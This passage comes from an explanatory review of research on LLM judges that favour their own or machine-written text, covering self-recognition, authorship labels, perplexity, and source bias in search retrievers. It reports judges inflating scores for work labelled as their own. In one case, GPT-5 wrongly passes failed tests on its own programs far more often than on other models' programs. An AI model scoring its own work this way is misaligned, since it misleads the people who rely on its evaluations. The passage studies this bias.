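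In this explanation, the judge identifies a text as its own because it favors the text, which reverses the original argument. This could also account for some of the findings of Panickssery and colleagues, where GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, seemed best at recognizing itself and the weaker models struggled to tell their summaries from those of stronger ones. It would explain why untrained Llama 2 gave such similar answers to the two questions.

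Davidson and colleagues had no independent measure of which answers were best, and they describe this part of their account as a conjecture. The models may also genuinely recognize some of their own answers. Claude 3 Opus often gave a mild refusal before answering, and Llama 3 70B tended to compliment the user. Models identified their own answers more accurately when such openings were present. Among answers of at most 100 words, Claude identified its own 82% of the time when there was a preamble, compared with 62% when there was neither a preamble nor a refusal. The 62% figure is still above chance, though a model that writes strong answers could reach it just by picking the better one.

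*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 texts of about 500 words. The models then judged all of the texts one at a time. When asked whether they had written a text, they answered correctly 82% of the time for the short texts and 72% for the long ones. A model that always answered no would have scored 90%, because each had written only a tenth of the texts. When asked to choose the author from a list of all ten models, they were right about 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

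The models guessed that a GPT or Claude model was the author 94% of the time for the short texts and almost 98% of the time for the long ones, though GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. Some models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and they often treated GPT and Claude as top-tier and linked good writing to those names. As in the earlier experiment, the models seem to have inferred authorship from quality, but most attributed good writing to famous models rather than to themselves.

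Part of this failure may come from the test, since judging a single text is harder than comparing two, as Panickssery and colleagues also found. A model may also lack information about its own name. GPT-5 at one point rejected "gpt-5" as a made-up option because it had no record of such a model being released. But almost all the models gave the correct family name when asked who they were, so missing names can't explain most of the errors. A "no" may also reflect caution. In one case, GPT-5's reasoning included a rule against claiming authorship without certainty, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have trained their models not to recognize themselves.

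They conclude that self-recognition is probably not the main reason models prefer their own text, and suggest familiar style as a likelier one. This seems right for explicit recognition, because its accuracy varies too much with the task to support a steady preference. Even the ranking of models changes. Panickssery and colleagues cite an earlier test on short fables in which GPT-3.5 recognized its own work better than GPT-4, which scored below 50%. This argument doesn't rule out implicit recognition, since a model could fail all of these explicit tests and still react to its own text.

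### Telling a judge that a text is its own

The two premises need separate tests, which Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They used ten models from nine developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They gave each model the same pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model chose the 20 it thought most useful for a single story, and did so 30 times. The judges scored these sets, so only the choice of sentences, not their wording, could reveal which model had made a set. From these choices, a simple statistical classifier identified the correct model 50.7% of the time, about five times the rate of guessing.

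In the first experiment, the ten models scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence, without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points above the rest, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points below. But most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that allowed for how good each model's selections were and how strictly each judge scored. After this adjustment, models still rated their own selections 0.18 points higher on average. The difference fell to 0.003 points when the researchers left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given almost every selection similar scores.

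Excluding judges after seeing their scores can bias a result, so the researchers ran a second analysis that kept all ten and let the premium differ from judge to judge. The average premium was again not significant, but the judges varied considerably, as they did in the study by Yang and colleagues.

The second experiment added labels. The researchers paired one of each judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had scored almost equally in the first round. The judge then scored each selection again, sometimes under the label "your own selection" and sometimes under a label attributing it to "another language model", and half of the labels were false.

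| Who really made the selection | Average score, labeled as the judge's own | Average score, labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted the score by about 0.43 points, and the real source made almost no difference. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their unlabeled scores, six judges scored selections higher when they were labeled as their own and lower when they were labeled as another model's. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the increase was reliable, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease was.

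Earlier label experiments used real models' names, so the models' reputations could affect the scores. According to Chae and colleagues, Saraf and colleagues (2025) found that the name Claude raised scores from three commercial judges and the name Gemini lowered them, so Gemini appeared to underrate its own work. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by not naming any model.

They also repeated the label test on 90 research proposals, which a separate model had first rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 and the novelty score by slightly more, but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

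These experiments support the second premise, since recent models give more credit to work they take to be their own, at least on these two tasks. The experiments do not support the first premise, because the judges showed no average preference when nobody told them whose work it was. Chae and colleagues suggest that the traces of authorship in a list of chosen sentences were too faint for the judges to detect. This limits the blind result, because ordinary prose contains many more clues than a selection of someone else's sentences, so a judge might recognize its own writing there. The experiment does show that a model can have a distinctive and detectable way of choosing sentences without favoring its own choices.

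The practical risk is clearest when the prompt identifies the model as the author. Developers sometimes do this by asking a model to review and improve "your previous answer". The model may then score the text too generously because of that label, even if it can't recognize its own writing.

### What recognition predicts about other companies' text

Self-recognition can't explain why Llama prefers a product listing written by GPT-4 to one written by a human. Telling the judge that another model wrote the listing probably wouldn't help the listing either, since eight of the ten judges in Chae and colleagues' experiment gave selections lower scores once they were labeled as the work of "another language model".

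A model that mistakes another company's text for its own could favor that text too. GPT-3.5 often identified Claude's answers as its own, and it could have rated them higher as a result. But if it claimed those answers because it already considered them the best, its preference for them must have another cause, and mistaken recognition could only strengthen that preference.

A broader version of the argument avoids this problem. Perhaps a judge recognizes text written by any language model and values it for that reason. The first premise is then easier to accept, because the models Panickssery and colleagues tested could tell their own summaries from human ones more easily than from other models' summaries. The second premise becomes that judges give more credit to text they identify as machine-written, which experiments with labels can test directly.

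Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used *Exercises in Style*, a book by the French writer Raymond Queneau that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of these retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of the two passages better matched the intended style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped. In a second study, 14 models compared passages by each of the 14 with Queneau's.

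| Judges and writers | Machine text chosen, no labels | Machine text chosen, correct labels | Machine text chosen, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging GPT-4's text | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models judging GPT-4's text | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 models judging text by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

The models favored whichever passage was labeled as human-written. Swapping the labels changed how often they chose GPT-4's text by 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for people. All 13 models showed this effect, from GPT-3.5 to 2025 models such as Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.

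The original labels named a famous author and a piece of software, so prestige could have caused some of the shift. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with a label crediting the machine text to "an award-winning AI". The shift was similar in size each time.

One exercise shows how far a label can outweigh the text. The task was to tell the story without using the letter "e". GPT-4's version breaks this rule nine times, while the human version never does. With correct labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 cases. When it was labeled as human-written, they chose it in 23 of 36, and one model praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose the faulty version less often under the false label than under the true one, though only about thirty people saw each labeling.

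According to Chae and colleagues, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) also found that model judges rank a text higher when it is labeled as written by a human than when it is labeled as written by a language model. These results count against the explicit form of the broader version. A judge that explicitly sorted texts into human and machine, then applied the attitude it shows toward these labels, would rate the machine text lower. If judges do identify machine text when they see no labels, they prefer it despite identifying it.

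Without labels, the 13 models chose GPT-4's passages slightly less often than people did, so they showed no general preference for machine text on this material, possibly because their training data included Queneau's well-known book. Literary style may also be a special case, because many people doubt that machines can be creative, and Haverals and Martin think models learned this attitude from human writing and preference training. Authorship may matter less when models judge product listings.

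Recognition also affects human preferences. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), ten annotators compared human and machine texts from six datasets. They preferred the human text when they could clearly tell which one it was, and otherwise tended to favor the machine text. Some of the people who rejected GPT-4's product listings in Laurito and colleagues' study may also have done so because they noticed that the text sounded like a chatbot. If so, human aversion to machine prose explains part of the gap between models and people, but not why the models preferred those listings.

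The broader version remains possible only in its implicit form, in which something in machine text raises the judge's score without the judge classing the text as AI-written. The label experiments don't rule this out, because a label can trigger attitudes that the text alone does not. But the signal would have to be a feature that models from different companies put into their prose and that people mostly don't. Once researchers identify that feature, they can test whether judges also reward it in human writing. If judges do, they are responding to the feature itself, and recognition of a machine author isn't needed to explain the preference.

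## Low perplexity read as quality

A judge could favor machine-written text without recognizing that a machine wrote it, if it rates text as better when the text is easier for it to predict. On this account, a judge favors its own answers because it usually predicts them best, and it should also favor anyone else's text that it predicts equally well.

### How to calculate perplexity

The calculation starts from the probability that the model gave to each token. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal. It is zero if the model was certain of the token and grows as the token becomes less likely. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

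perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. With natural logarithms, the surprisals are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 2.079. Their average is 1.213, so the perplexity is exp(1.213), or 3.36. A second text, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, has an average surprisal of 0.866 and a perplexity of 2.38. Apart from their order, which doesn't affect the average, the probabilities differ only in that one token has 1/8 in the first text and 1/2 in the second.

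Some studies report surprisal, likelihood or log probability instead of perplexity. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that surprisal, log probability and perplexity are different ways of expressing the same quantity.

Because perplexity depends on the model, a high value can be misleading. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) points out that high surprisal can mean either that a text is unusual or that the model failed to anticipate predictable words. Raw values from different models are also hard to compare. According to *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020), a larger vocabulary artificially raises a model's perplexity because the model has more tokens to choose from. The safe comparison is between two texts scored by the same model.

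Perplexity also depends on the prompt. If the answer "Canberra" is a single token, a model might give it a probability of 1/5,000 with nothing before it, for a perplexity of 5,000. After the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the probability might be 1/2 and the perplexity 2. Leaving out the prompt distorts the perplexity of short texts most, because they have few later tokens to offset an unlikely first one.

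Even when the question is included, a model can give an answer a misleadingly low probability. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found that this happens when the answer supplied to the model doesn't match the way it usually responds. For example, a model that normally begins with "The capital is" may give a bare "Canberra" a low probability even though it can answer the question correctly.

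### Early evidence from news summaries

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with those of human experts. The summaries came from a public collection of 100 articles, each summarized by 16 different systems. They grouped the summaries by rating and calculated each group's average perplexity with an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, because OpenAI did not release GPT-4's token probabilities. The table shows the results for coherence.

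| Coherence rating | Average perplexity, rated by GPT-4 | Average perplexity, rated by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

The experts' favorite summaries were slightly more predictable than those they disliked. For GPT-4, the difference was more than six times as large. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of predictable articles. Such articles might be easier to summarize well, but the experts didn't rate their summaries higher. Stureborg and colleagues call GPT-4's preference for predictable text familiarity bias, after the finding in psychology that people come to like things just because they have encountered them before.

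*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) measured the same tendency more directly by subtracting human scores from a judge's scores and checking whether the difference rose with the likelihood of the text. The difference rose for judges based on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, both when they scored descriptions of structured data and when they scored grammar corrections. Subtracting the human scores matters because predictable text may be better on average. Errors and incoherent sentences raise perplexity, and human readers dislike them too.

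### Judges and people at the same perplexity difference

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) conducted the main study of perplexity as a cause of own-model preference, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a preprint first released in 2024. They used 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Eight of the models in the dialogues also served as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six open models from 2023, including two versions of Vicuna. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders.

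The researchers first measured own-model preference by comparing how often a judge agrees with the human vote in two situations:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, when people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer, when people preferred that one)

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them (0.945). They preferred the other model's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118 of them (about 0.425). The difference, 0.520, was the highest score among the eight models. Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B also had sizable positive scores, while three of the weaker models had slightly negative ones.

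However, this formula can give an unbiased judge a high bias score. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people vote for the better answer 90% of the time. They then cast 82 votes for GPT-4, of which 81 are right, and 18 votes for its rivals, of which only 9 are right. A perfect judge would agree only with the correct votes, so its bias score would be 81/82 − 9/18, or about 0.49. When one model usually gives the better answer, many of the votes against it are mistakes. GPT-4's score of 0.520 is therefore weak evidence of favoritism, and a weak model can get a negative score for the same reason.

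The perplexity test doesn't depend on this formula. Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of both answers in each pair, with the user's question included, and grouped the pairs by the size of the difference. In each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the more predictable answer, the one with lower perplexity. If people choose that answer 60% of the time in one group and the judge chooses it 75% of the time, the judge's excess preference for predictable text is 15 percentage points.

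Five of the six open models clearly favored answers with lower perplexity, and in four of them the tendency was stronger than in people. Wataoka and colleagues then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that did not. At the same perplexity difference, four of the six judges treated their own answers much like other answers, while Dolly and StableLM, two of the weakest models, did not. All six gave their own answers lower perplexity on average than other models' answers. The researchers conclude that judges favor predictable text in general, and that they prefer their own text because it is especially predictable to them.

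The conclusion fits those four models, but the researchers base it on plotted curves, where a difference of a few points would be hard to see. One of the four, the OpenAssistant model built on Pythia, also complicates it. That model favored predictable answers more than people did, and its own answers were more predictable to it than others' were, yet its own-preference score was negative. Given how the formula works, poor answers may explain that score, but then the score can't be used to measure the own-model preference that perplexity is supposed to explain.

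The larger gap is the missing perplexity test for GPT-4, which had the highest bias score of the eight judges. OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the researchers had to leave both out. They added several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, whose judgments all tracked perplexity more closely than people's did. But Chatbot Arena had no human votes on those models' own answers, so they judged only other models' text. Their results strengthen the case that judges favor predictable text, but they don't test whether perplexity explains a strong judge's preference for its own text.

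### Why a judge might reward predictability, and why it might only appear to

The judge model is not given a perplexity score, so perplexity could directly affect its verdict only if its internal state after reading a text contained some information about how predictable the text was, and that information made a favorable verdict more likely.

Training could produce such a link. Wataoka and colleagues note that language models learn by reducing perplexity, first on large collections of text and then on example dialogues. Text that still has high perplexity afterward probably resembles little of the training text, and may come from a field the model handles poorly. A judge could then give it a lower score, much as a human reviewer might mark down a paper they can't follow. Predictability is also often a useful sign of quality, since fluent, grammatical text is usually easier to predict. A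 judge that learned to rely on this sign could keep using it where it doesn't help, such as when both texts are fluent and one is just more conventional.

A competing explanation is that low perplexity and high scores have a common cause, and that perplexity itself has no effect on the scores. If a judge model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that error will make it both predict "Sydney" easily and mark it as correct. Style could work the same way. Training might lead a model to write in a certain style and, separately, to score that style highly, so the text it prefers would also be text it predicts well. The comparison with human voters doesn't show which explanation is right, because factual errors and learned style preferences would also make a judge favor low-perplexity text more than people do.

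In an example from Wataoka and colleagues that fits this reading, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by saying that, as a language model, it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. The researchers suggest that strong models may choose between comparable answers by how well each follows the policies the model has learned, which would explain the choice without perplexity. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) likewise finds that an answer's style and the judge's post-training data influence own-model preference. But changing either would also change the judge's perplexity, so this result fits both readings.

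As described earlier, Chae and colleagues found that judges score a selection higher when it is labeled as their own. Perplexity can't explain this preference, because the selection is the same under either label.

### Tests on other judges

The judges in the study by Awuni and colleagues, all models from 2024, gave tokens in their own family's answers an average log probability of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other families' answers. Those are perplexities of about 2 and 4. Accounting for this difference removed more than half of the same-family effect, but the rest was still statistically significant.

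A general measure of how similar two models' answers are in meaning and style did not predict the judges' choices. This is some evidence against the view that perplexity merely stands in for style, but the measure doesn't capture features such as lists, markdown or hedging. The researchers also calculated perplexity from only the first 400 characters of each answer, which in many cases would cover little more than the opening. They did not check whether a longer sample would change the result.

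Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the perplexity explanation on newer models and found that it did not account for all own-model preference. Their judges marked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that the answer either meets or fails, instead of choosing between texts. Two of the three task sets have criteria that a program can check. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with automatic tests. The third, HealthBench, contains medical conversations with criteria written by people, for which the researchers used a majority vote of five large models as the reference.

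The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They divided this error rate for the judge's own answers by its average error rate for models from other families. A ratio of 1 means the judge didn't favor its own answers. GPT-5 had the most extreme ratio, about 20 on LiveCodeBench, where it wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed. Most ratios were far lower. Qwen3 235B had a ratio of 0.83 on the same problems, and most judges were between 1.0 and 1.3 on IFEval.

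A strong model's mistakes may simply be harder to spot, so the researchers repeated the comparison among answers that were about equally hard to judge. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. It fell to zero in the fourth, which held the answers easiest to judge. But equal difficulty for the average judge doesn't rule out the shared errors described earlier.

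To test perplexity, Pombal and colleagues used the nine judges with open weights: the Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B. They split the answers each judge had marked into four equal groups by that judge's perplexity, then recalculated the ratio within each group. If judges favor their own answers only because those answers are predictable, the ratio should be close to 1 when the answers are about equally predictable. The table shows the result for the quarter with the lowest perplexity. Its first column of figures is the simple average of the nine judges' ordinary ratios. The researchers may have pooled the judges differently, so the comparison with that average is only rough.

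| Tasks | All answers (simple average) | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Judge says the answer is its own | Judge says it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.79 | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Among the most predictable answers, judges still favored their own programs by a clear margin (ratio 1.48, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61) and their own medical answers by a very small one (1.03, 1.01 to 1.06). They showed no sign of a preference on IFEval (0.94, 0.89 to 1.03). The less predictable groups contained so few of the judges' own answers that the ratios there are too uncertain to use.

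Pombal and colleagues take the first two results as evidence that own-model preference persists when perplexity is held constant. But a group containing a quarter of all answers is wide enough that a judge's own answers may still be more predictable than the others in it. This could account for the ratio of 1.03 and perhaps for part of the 1.48. The rest of the coding result is harder to attribute to perplexity, although shared errors remain a possible explanation. The test excluded GPT-5 and the two Claude models, again including the judge with the strongest preference, because their perplexities could not be measured without public weights.

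The last two columns seem to support self-recognition instead. The researchers asked each judge whether it had written each answer, and the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for its own answers that it claimed and 0.72 for those it didn't. But Davidson and colleagues found that models tend to claim the answers they consider best, so a judge that wrongly believes a program works may both pass it and claim it, without recognition causing the error. Across all twelve judges, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was also 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers and 5.32 for the longest. Longer programs are probably harder to check, which again suggests that judges favor themselves most when they are least able to verify an answer.

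This test has limited bearing on choices between product listings. Predictable wording can do little to influence a judge deciding whether a program passes a test, and the researchers found that judges favored their own model's answers much more strongly when comparing two answers directly. The researchers also tested only whether perplexity explains a judge's preference for its own text, not whether judges favor predictable text by other writers.

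Zhou and colleagues studied how language affects direct comparisons between answers. They gave model judges exam questions with one correct and one incorrect answer, in English and 14 other languages. When the question was in English, the judges usually preferred an English answer to one in another language. English makes up much of models' training data, so this could have been a preference for low perplexity.

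To test this, the researchers first had to remove the perplexity caused by unfamiliar phrasing. They recorded how the judge would answer each question, had GPT-4.1 rephrase the exam's answers to match, and calculated perplexity only over the words that carried the answer. For M-Prometheus-14B, an open model trained to judge text in many languages, the correlation between the perplexity difference and the strength of preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in the judge's preferences (the square of the correlation). At the same perplexity difference, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English. The part of the preference that perplexity didn't explain was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

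The researchers acknowledge that their perplexity figures contain noise, which would weaken the correlation and make the bias not explained by perplexity look larger. Their method also removes most of the difference in style between answers. That suits a study of language bias, but it would largely hide the effect of predictable style if that is why judges favor machine prose. The results show that perplexity can be a fairly weak guide to a judge's choices between short factual answers. They are weaker evidence about longer prose, where style can vary more.

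### What perplexity predicts about other companies' text

Unlike self-recognition, the perplexity explanation can account for a preference for text from another company's model. If it is correct, a judge will favor a machine-written text over a human one to the extent that the judge's own perplexity is lower on the machine text. The writer's identity and perplexity don't matter. For Llama to prefer GPT-4's product listings for this reason, they must be easier for Llama to predict than the human listings.

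Text written by one model might have low perplexity under another because models from different companies may have learned roughly the same probabilities from similar text. If so, a token that GPT-4 generates will usually have a high probability under Llama as well. People more often choose words that no model would have ranked highly. Post-training may increase this difference by making assistants' prose more uniform.

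Suppose a judge has a perplexity of 2 on its own text, 4 on text by another company's model and 8 on human text. The first two figures are close to those Awuni and colleagues measured for the judge's own family and other families, while the third is an assumption. The judge should then prefer both machine texts to the human one. But it should also prefer its own text to the other company's, because perplexity doubles between those two, just as it does between the other company's text and the human text. A general preference for machine text would therefore normally come with a substantial preference for the judge's own model.

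Laurito and colleagues' product listings don't fit this pattern. In Żatuchin's re-analysis, the five judges chose one another's listings almost as often as their own. Perplexity could still explain these choices if all the machine-written listings were about equally predictable to the judges, which is possible because the models wrote from the same lists of features. It could also explain them if, once a text is predictable enough, making it more predictable no longer makes judges more likely to choose it. If neither is true, something other than perplexity must account for most of the preference.

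The judges also chose GPT-4's listings over human ones far more often than they chose GPT-3.5's. If perplexity were the main cause, GPT-4's prose would have to be more predictable than GPT-3.5's to the judge models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. There is no obvious reason to expect this, since GPT-4 writes better than GPT-3.5 but not necessarily more conventionally.

Existing measurements give little evidence of how far models from different companies agree on which text is predictable. Stureborg and colleagues found that one model's perplexity could help predict another model's ratings, but both models came from OpenAI. The judges in the studies by Wataoka and Awuni read only machine-written answers, so the studies couldn't test the comparison that matters here, whether a model predicts a rival company's text better than human text. Their results show only that a model predicts its own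 or its family's text better than other machine text.

Researchers could make that comparison with the original product listings, because three of the five judges, Llama, Mixtral and Qwen, have openly available weights. They would run each of these three on the human listings and those by all five models, using the experiment's prompt, and compare perplexities within each judge. If GPT-4's listings were no more predictable to Llama than the human ones, perplexity could not explain Llama's choice. If they were much more predictable, perplexity could explain it, but the real cause could still be style or shared training. Awuni and colleagues point out that a direct test would have to change a text's predictability while keeping its quality the same. Other researchers have tried this on the models that rank search results.

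## Search rankers that favor low-perplexity documents

A neural retriever is a model that ranks documents by how well they match a search query. The retrievers discussed here use an encoder, a language model that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) instead of continuing it. The encoder processes the query and each document separately, often averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a text to get a single vector. The relevance score is the dot product of the query's vector and the document's vector, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but in an example with three, if the query's vector is (1, 2, 0), a document with the vector (2, 1, 1) scores 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 and ranks above one with the vector (0, 1, 3), which scores 2.

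Most of the encoders are versions or close relatives of BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in words hidden from a text. Developers usually then train the encoder on queries paired with relevant passages, so that relevant passages score higher than others for a given query. The standard dataset is Microsoft's MS MARCO, from 2016, which contains real search queries and passages that annotators marked as relevant to them.

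Such a retriever writes no documents, so it can't be recognizing its own text, and it hasn't gone through an assistant's post-training. If it favors machine-written documents, the preference must have another cause.

### The first reports of source bias

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported this preference in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* and called it source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. Llama 2 rewrote every passage in two collections without changing the meaning. SciFact, a set of scientific texts, has 5,183 passages, and NQ320K, a set built on questions people had typed into Google, has 109,739. The retrievers then searched a pool containing both versions of every passage. The table shows how often the top result was a relevant original passage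 and how often it was a relevant rewrite.

| Retriever | SciFact, human | SciFact, machine | NQ320K, human | NQ320K, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 15.3% | 24.7% | 22.2% | 29.1% |
| TAS-B | 20.0% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 27.6% |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| BERM (figures from the original study) | 16.3% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 31.6% |

These studies usually report a relative difference, which is the human figure minus the machine figure, divided by the average of the two. For ANCE on SciFact, that gives −9.4/20, or −47%, with negative values meaning a preference for machine text. Over the top five results, the difference shrinks to −14%, which suggests that the two versions usually rank close together, with the machine version slightly ahead.

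### Using the rewriting to isolate perplexity

In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that low perplexity causes this bias. They measured perplexity by hiding words and checking how well BERT could restore them.

In the first experiment, Llama 2 rewrote documents at several temperatures. At lower temperatures, a model picks less likely tokens less often, so its text is more predictable. Human annotators nearly always found a rewritten document and its original equally relevant to the query. But the ranker ANCE gave higher average scores to the rewrites with lower average perplexity, with correlations stronger than −0.8 in all three collections tested. Correlations between averages can be this strong even if perplexity has little influence on any single document's score.

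To estimate the effect more directly, Wang and colleagues had to deal with differences in meaning. A research paper is harder to predict than a casual conversation, and it may also match a query better or worse. Economists handle such problems with an instrumental variable, something that changes the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. Here the instrument is the source of the document, human or machine, and it must meet three conditions:

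1. Machine rewriting changes a document's perplexity.
2. The source of a document is unrelated to its meaning. Wang and colleagues argue that this holds because a model can rewrite a document on any subject.
3. Rewriting affects the relevance score only through perplexity.

The method uses two regressions. The first predicts perplexity from the source alone, and the second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. Because the source has only two values, the result amounts to a ratio:

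effect of perplexity = (average machine score − average human score) / (average machine perplexity − average human perplexity)

If rewriting a document lowers its perplexity by 0.4 and raises its score by 0.2, the estimated effect is 0.2/−0.4 = −0.5 points of score per unit of perplexity.

Wang and colleagues calculated this for six retrievers on three collections: DL19 (general web search), TREC-COVID (biomedical research) and SCIDOCS (scientific papers). Sixteen of the 18 estimates were negative, as their explanation predicts, and ten of those were statistically significant, only one of them from SCIDOCS. They call the effect relatively weak, but point out that a ranking depends only on which score is higher, so a slight advantage can put the machine-written version first.

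The weak point is the third condition. The ratio attributes the whole effect of rewriting on the score to perplexity. If rewriting also makes a document clearer, and the retriever scores clearer documents higher, the method counts that increase as an effect of perplexity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rewritten documents may be more coherent and pleasant to read. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that machine versions also tend to be shorter and to use more specific words. Length doesn't explain the preference, because retrievers trained on relevance labels still favored machine versions that the researchers had lengthened, but the other differences might.

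The estimates for ANCE and RoBERTa on TREC-COVID also fit the explanation badly. Both effects were positive, though not significant, so the machine versions did not score higher on average. Yet both retrievers clearly favored machine text when ranking that collection, with relative differences of −34% and −48%. In the regression, perplexity does not account for that preference.

### Why ranking might reward predictability

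Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for a retriever to reward low perplexity. The encoder first learns to predict hidden words and then to match queries with documents, and it represents a document with the same vectors in both tasks. Let *L*₁ be the average surprisal of the document's tokens, and *L*₂ the relevance score with its sign reversed, so that training tries to make both small. The gradient of each shows how it changes as the document's vectors **d** change. Under certain conditions, they prove that

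∂*L*₂/∂**d** = *K* ⊙ ∂*L*₁/∂**d**

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry and every entry of *K* is positive. Moving the vectors in the direction that most improves word prediction therefore also raises the relevance score.

The proof assumes that the averaged vectors of a query and a relevant document point in the same direction. It also assumes that the weight matrix *W* of the decoder, the part of the model that turns vectors back into word probabilities, satisfies *WW*ᵀ = *I*, and that the encoder and decoder still reverse each other after relevance training. Wang and colleagues defend these assumptions as reasonable approximations, but they also replace the usual formula for word probabilities with a simpler linear one. To apply the result to rewritten documents, they treat the rewriting as a small change, although it can alter almost every sentence. The theorem therefore shows a possible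 link between the two tasks but doesn't establish that the link exists in a working retriever.

### Correcting the scores

The researchers then used their estimate to correct the rankings without retraining the retrievers:

corrected score = original score − (estimated effect × perplexity)

Since the estimated effect is normally negative, the correction gives high-perplexity documents a bonus. The estimate for each retriever comes from just 128 samples from DL19's training data and is applied to all three collections. The table shows the relative difference over the top three results before and after correction.

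| Retriever | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −24% → +6% | −40% → −18% | −3% → +29% |
| RoBERTa | −36% → +4% | −48% → −11% | −31% → +32% |
| ANCE | −21% → +35% | −34% → −2% | −2% → +26% |
| TAS-B | −49% → −10% | −73% → −37% | −2% → +23% |
| Contriever | −22% → −5% | −62% → −31% | −7% → +2% |
| coCondenser | −19% → +10% | −68% → −45% | −6% → +1% |

Every ranking moved toward human text. The correction was too weak for TREC-COVID and too strong for most retrievers on SCIDOCS, where it turned a slight preference for machine text into a large preference for human text. Ranking quality usually fell by less than two points on a 100-point scale, though BERT lost about eight on TREC-COVID.

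The correction can be useful even if perplexity isn't the cause. A bonus for any feature more common in human writing would also move human documents up the rankings, so these results add little evidence that perplexity is the cause.

### Retrievers before and after relevance training

Wang and colleagues call source bias an inherent problem of retrievers built on pretrained language models, but their six retrievers had all gone through relevance training. Xion and Nejdl tested models without that training. These models had learned from unlabeled text, for example by treating two excerpts from the same document as a match.

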